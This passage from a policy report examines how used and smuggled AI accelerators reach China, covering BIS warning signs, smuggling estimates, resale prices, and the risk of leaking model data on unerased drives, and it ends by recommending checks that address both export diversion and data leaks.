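A sale between two companies in the United States is not an export. But a seller who knows that the buyer intends to break export-control rules cannot legally go ahead with the sale, and BIS warns sellers not to "self-blind" to avoid finding out.

### BIS's warning signs and checks

BIS's guidance from May 2025 describes 11 warning signs that a buyer may be a front for someone else. Some concern the buyer's history, such as no purchases of advanced chips before October 2022 or a sharp rise in purchases afterwards. Others concern its identity, such as a home address for an order too large for personal use, almost no online presence, or an address shared with a sanctioned company. Other warning signs are that the equipment is going to a freight company or mail center, that nobody will say where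 it will run, or that a rental company cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese companies.

Many honest buyers of used equipment would show some of these signs. A company founded in 2024 would have bought no advanced chips before 2022, and it might buy second-hand A100s because it cannot afford new ones. A single sign is better treated as a reason to ask questions than to refuse the sale.

The warning sign with the fewest innocent explanations is a buyer whose data center lacks enough power, cooling or space for the servers. The 1,200 GPU servers in the eBay cluster would draw almost 8 MW at about 6.5 kW each, not counting the management servers and cooling. A real buyer of that cluster should have little trouble showing that it has a site able to run the servers.

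BIS also recommends seven checks, including looking up when a customer was founded and who owns it, and telling customers which sales need a license. It advises sellers to obtain a signed statement about the final user and written confirmation from the data center that the user may operate there. BIS considers a site visit or an independent audit good practice, and it advises extra care with data centers of 10 MW or more.

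BIS suggests that a customer planning to resell the goods use its statement to name the next buyer and promise to pass the export rules on to its own customers. But the customer can also declare that it is buying for stock, as many dealers honestly do because they don't yet have a buyer. In those cases, the record may end at the first warehouse.

### Weights on an exported drive

In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled certain model weights under a new export class, 4E091. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster confirms that this also removed class 4E091. No export class now covers model weights specifically.

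Weights left on a drive may still be subject to general export law. BIS has long counted physically shipping software out of the United States as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The withdrawn class treated weights as technology rather than software, but sending controlled technology abroad is also an export. A seller who ships an unerased drive abroad is therefore probably exporting its contents as well as the drive.

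That export would usually not need a license. Goods and information without a specific classification generally need one only for certain destinations, buyers and uses, such as embargoed countries, sanctioned companies or weapons programs. Weights that a developer has already made available for anyone to download are generally outside the rules. This is an inference from how the rules work, since BIS does not appear to have ruled on weights left on used drives.

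A seller may need an export license to send a Chinese company a $1,900 used A100, but probably not to send an ordinary buyer in China a drive containing a complete secret model. Trade-secret and privacy law apply to the drive, but they mostly help after a leak, so preventing one depends on the owner erasing it.

### How many accelerators reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Equivalence is based on computing power, so an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a newer B200 as more than two. The estimate covers hardware inside China but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

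Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts from chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe diverted or missing chips worth about 282,000 H100s. Some of those allegations may be wrong or exaggerated, and many other cases probably never came to light. With Epoch AI's middle values, that 80% of the reporting is accurate and that investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the basic calculation is:

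282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000

Epoch AI's own median for this side is lower, at about 530,000. Its model also includes the possibility that much of the equipment in the largest cases never reached China.

Lowering the detection rate alone from 80% to 10% would multiply the estimate by eight, but there is little evidence for what the rate should be. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives the range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

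The other estimate starts from the number of sellers inside China, where trading restricted chips is legal. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found roughly 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for yearly sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. Adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling gave a median of about 700,000 chips.

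The overlap between the two estimates is only moderately encouraging, because both ranges are very wide and some of the same chips may appear in both. Similar totals from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk add less support than they seem to, because Epoch AI adapted part of its method from the think tank's and ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure.

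Trade and purchasing records provide a separate check on the routes. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 per shipment. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

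These numbers are far smaller than Epoch AI's. At $25,000 per H100, the price implied by one case in Epoch AI's table, $13.4 million would buy about 540 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so it considers its totals almost certainly too low. Its findings are good evidence that these routes exist, but they don't establish how many chips move through them.

### New servers in the largest cases

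Smuggled equipment can leak a laboratory's data only if somebody used it before it was smuggled. Two cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table, or 89%, and both seem to involve mostly new equipment.

In the larger case, prosecutors accuse several employees of the US server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company, which passed many of them on to China. They say the company bought the servers from Supermicro and could not have stored or used so many. About half of the accelerators were B200s, a new model at the time. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, but whether the rest did is less certain. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

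Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the other large case. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while NVIDIA found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI treats the gap of 50,000 as possible diversion, but its model allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. In December 2026, the US Department of Justice charged an executive who had worked with Megaspeed, alleging that the executive redirected chips to China (Holt, 2026, *DOJ charges exec who worked with Megaspeed for allegedly redirecting NVIDIA chips*).

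Megaspeed reportedly bought its equipment from NVIDIA and the server maker Aivres, so it was probably new when it arrived. But a cloud company could run servers for its customers for some months before moving them, and the drives might then hold those customers' data. There is no public evidence that this happened at Megaspeed.

The other cases in the table total about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Most involve H100s, and several of the larger ones are valued at manufacturers' prices, which suggests the hardware was new. A plea deal supports the figure of 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case, so that figure is better established than those for the two largest cases. The table identifies only about 466 A100s, the model most likely to have been second-hand by then. These A100s make up 0.3% of the chips and 0.05% of the computing power.

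The table probably understates the trade in used equipment, because prosecutors and reporters are more likely to notice billion-dollar orders than a dealer who buys a few old servers at a time. Measuring by computing power also gives old machines less weight, even though an A100 server can have as many drives as a new server.

A rough calculation shows how much data used equipment might carry. Epoch AI's median for the number of smuggled chips is 466,000. Suppose that 5% had been used, that all of these traveled in eight-GPU servers, that one server in five kept its ten drives, and that owners had failed to erase 1% of those drives:

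466,000 × 0.05 ÷ 8 × 0.2 × 10 × 0.01 ≈ 58 drives

Every input except the number of chips is an assumption. Under the same assumptions about drives, a single legal sale of 1,200 servers with all their storage would release about 120 unerased drives. Ordinary resale could therefore leak more data than two years of smuggling.

### The used trade in China

Chinese demand for second-hand NVIDIA A100s and H100s surged in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, citing a report by the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes. NVIDIA had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US rules, but Chinese regulators effectively stopped companies from buying it. Some companies then stripped down older GPUs and rebuilt them into cheap systems for inference, which strains the hardware less than training does.

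The report does not give numbers or trace where the GPUs came from. Some of the A100s may have entered China legally before the controls began in 2022, in which case selling them there involves no smuggling. Any data on their servers would belong to Chinese owners. Companies that rebuild old GPUs into new machines also do not need the original drives.

Prices show how scarce restricted hardware has become. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that the price of A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000 by June 2026. The price of a new server with eight B300s, a recent NVIDIA model, also rose, from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to over 8 million ($1.1 million) six months later, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*. Traders blamed US investigations and stricter checks in Taiwan and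 Malaysia. Sources quoted in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* also cited strong demand from Chinese technology companies.

By November, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the US price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). A smuggler who bought a server at the US price and sold it for $3.4 million would make at least $2.7 million before other costs.

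Smugglers would make much less profit on old servers. The eBay cluster's asking price works out to about $50,000 per GPU server, including a share of the racks and other equipment. Someone who bought at that price and sold in China for $82,000 would gain about $32,000 per server. Core 4 asked about $87,000 for every eight A100s in its 240-GPU cluster, which would leave no profit. These are asking prices from different months, but the gap in profit is large enough to suggest that smugglers have far more reason to move new servers than retired ones.

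Repair shops are further evidence of older hardware in China. NVIDIA refuses to support or repair restricted products there, so other companies repair them. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) puts their number at around a dozen, citing two Shenzhen firms that mainly fix H100s. One repair company handles up to 500 NVIDIA chips a month and has a test area with 256 servers, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes other shops that salvage parts from dead boards.

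A broken H100 in Shenzhen has been used, but it may have been new when it entered China. The repair trade is therefore better evidence that smuggled chips are being used heavily than that smugglers deal in retired ones. Repairs also pose little risk of leaking data, unless a customer sends in a complete server with its drives.

### What diversion and data leaks share

Both diversion and data leakage can involve brokers. An owner may sell to a broker without learning who will receive the equipment, which makes it hard to stop a diversion or recover a drive that someone forgot to erase. A front company makes this harder because it is set up to hide the real buyer and may close soon after the sale.

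Smugglers also have reasons to destroy the records that would help after a leak. Removing an owner's inventory label hides where a server came from, and swapping serial numbers can make a diverted machine look as if it never left its approved location. If that server still holds a laboratory's data, whoever finds the data may not know whom to warn. A false destruction certificate can hide both the diversion and the data leak, because the owner believes the equipment was destroyed when a dealer has sold it with its drives.

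Diversion could also make a leak more harmful. A company that pays black-market prices for accelerators probably employs engineers who would recognize a checkpoint shard, and it may also compete with the laboratory that trained the model. There is no public case of a diverted server leaking a laboratory's data, so the concern is hypothetical.

The two problems often occur separately:

| Equipment | Readable data on it | No readable data |
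|---|---|---|
| Includes controlled accelerators | A used inference server sold with unerased drives: possible leak and possible diversion | A new B300 server, or a used A100 server without drives: possible diversion only |
| No controlled accelerators | A loose NVMe drive, storage server or management server: possible leak only | A V100 server without drives: neither |

The best-documented smuggling cases fall in the top right of the table, and the documented data leaks from other industries fall in the bottom left. Only equipment in the top left raises both export-control and data-leakage problems, and there is little evidence of how much of it has been resold.

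### Checks that would address both

An accurate list of parts helps most against both data leakage and export-control diversion. An owner who already records drives by serial number can add accelerators to the same list, so that investigators can later identify a GPU that turns up in the wrong country. Companies that sell whole servers often list only the servers, which is not detailed enough for either purpose.

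A list of serial numbers copied from labels is easy to defeat. Accelerators and NVMe drives also store their serial numbers electronically, so a technician can compare the stored number with the label. This would expose a simple label swap, but it would not stop someone who can alter the stored number, much as sellers altered the usage records on Seagate's drives.

The next most useful check is to establish who will use the equipment and where. BIS's suggested customer statement already covers this, and an owner could add a requirement that buyers return any drive that arrives with data on it. The requirement would need to bind later buyers too. It would be almost impossible to enforce against a front company, so it would mainly help with honest dealers, who handle most of the equipment that careless owners release.

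| Check | Effect on diversion | Effect on data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| List every accelerator and drive by serial number | Helps investigators trace chips | Exposes missing drives and helps trace finds |
| Identify the final user and location | Can expose a front company | Helps the owner recover an overlooked drive |
| Open and inspect servers before shipping | Confirms which controlled chips are leaving | Finds overlooked drives, DPUs and USB keys |
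| Visit the buyer's data center after the sale | Can show that equipment is missing | Little, because the drives have already left |
| Obtain an export license | Lets BIS refuse the sale | None |
| Erase drives and read back a sample | None | Removes the data and tests the process |

Inspecting servers before shipping is worthwhile for a small sale, and the labor cost is also modest for a cluster priced at tens of millions of dollars. At an assumed 15 minutes each, opening 1,200 machines would take 300 hours, or about two weeks for four technicians. They could also remove the drives and record the serial numbers while the cases are open.

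Post-sale visits to check who is using the equipment are harder to arrange for used hardware than for new. NVIDIA can ask its large customers to show their servers because those customers want its support and future chips. The previous owner of a retired A100 has no such leverage over someone who buys it three sales later. C4ADS calls for "meaningful post-sale end-user verification", but for old hardware this may have to rely on dealers' records and government inspectors.

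Some proposed safeguards could work against each other. An owner who removes every drive to protect its data may then resell the server without thinking about exports, although the server still needs the same export license. An owner who sells only to well-known local dealers may feel safe about exports and check the drives less carefully. Companies often have export lawyers review the buyer and a separate security department review the drives. If both departments had to sign a single sale record, they would at least see the same list of parts.
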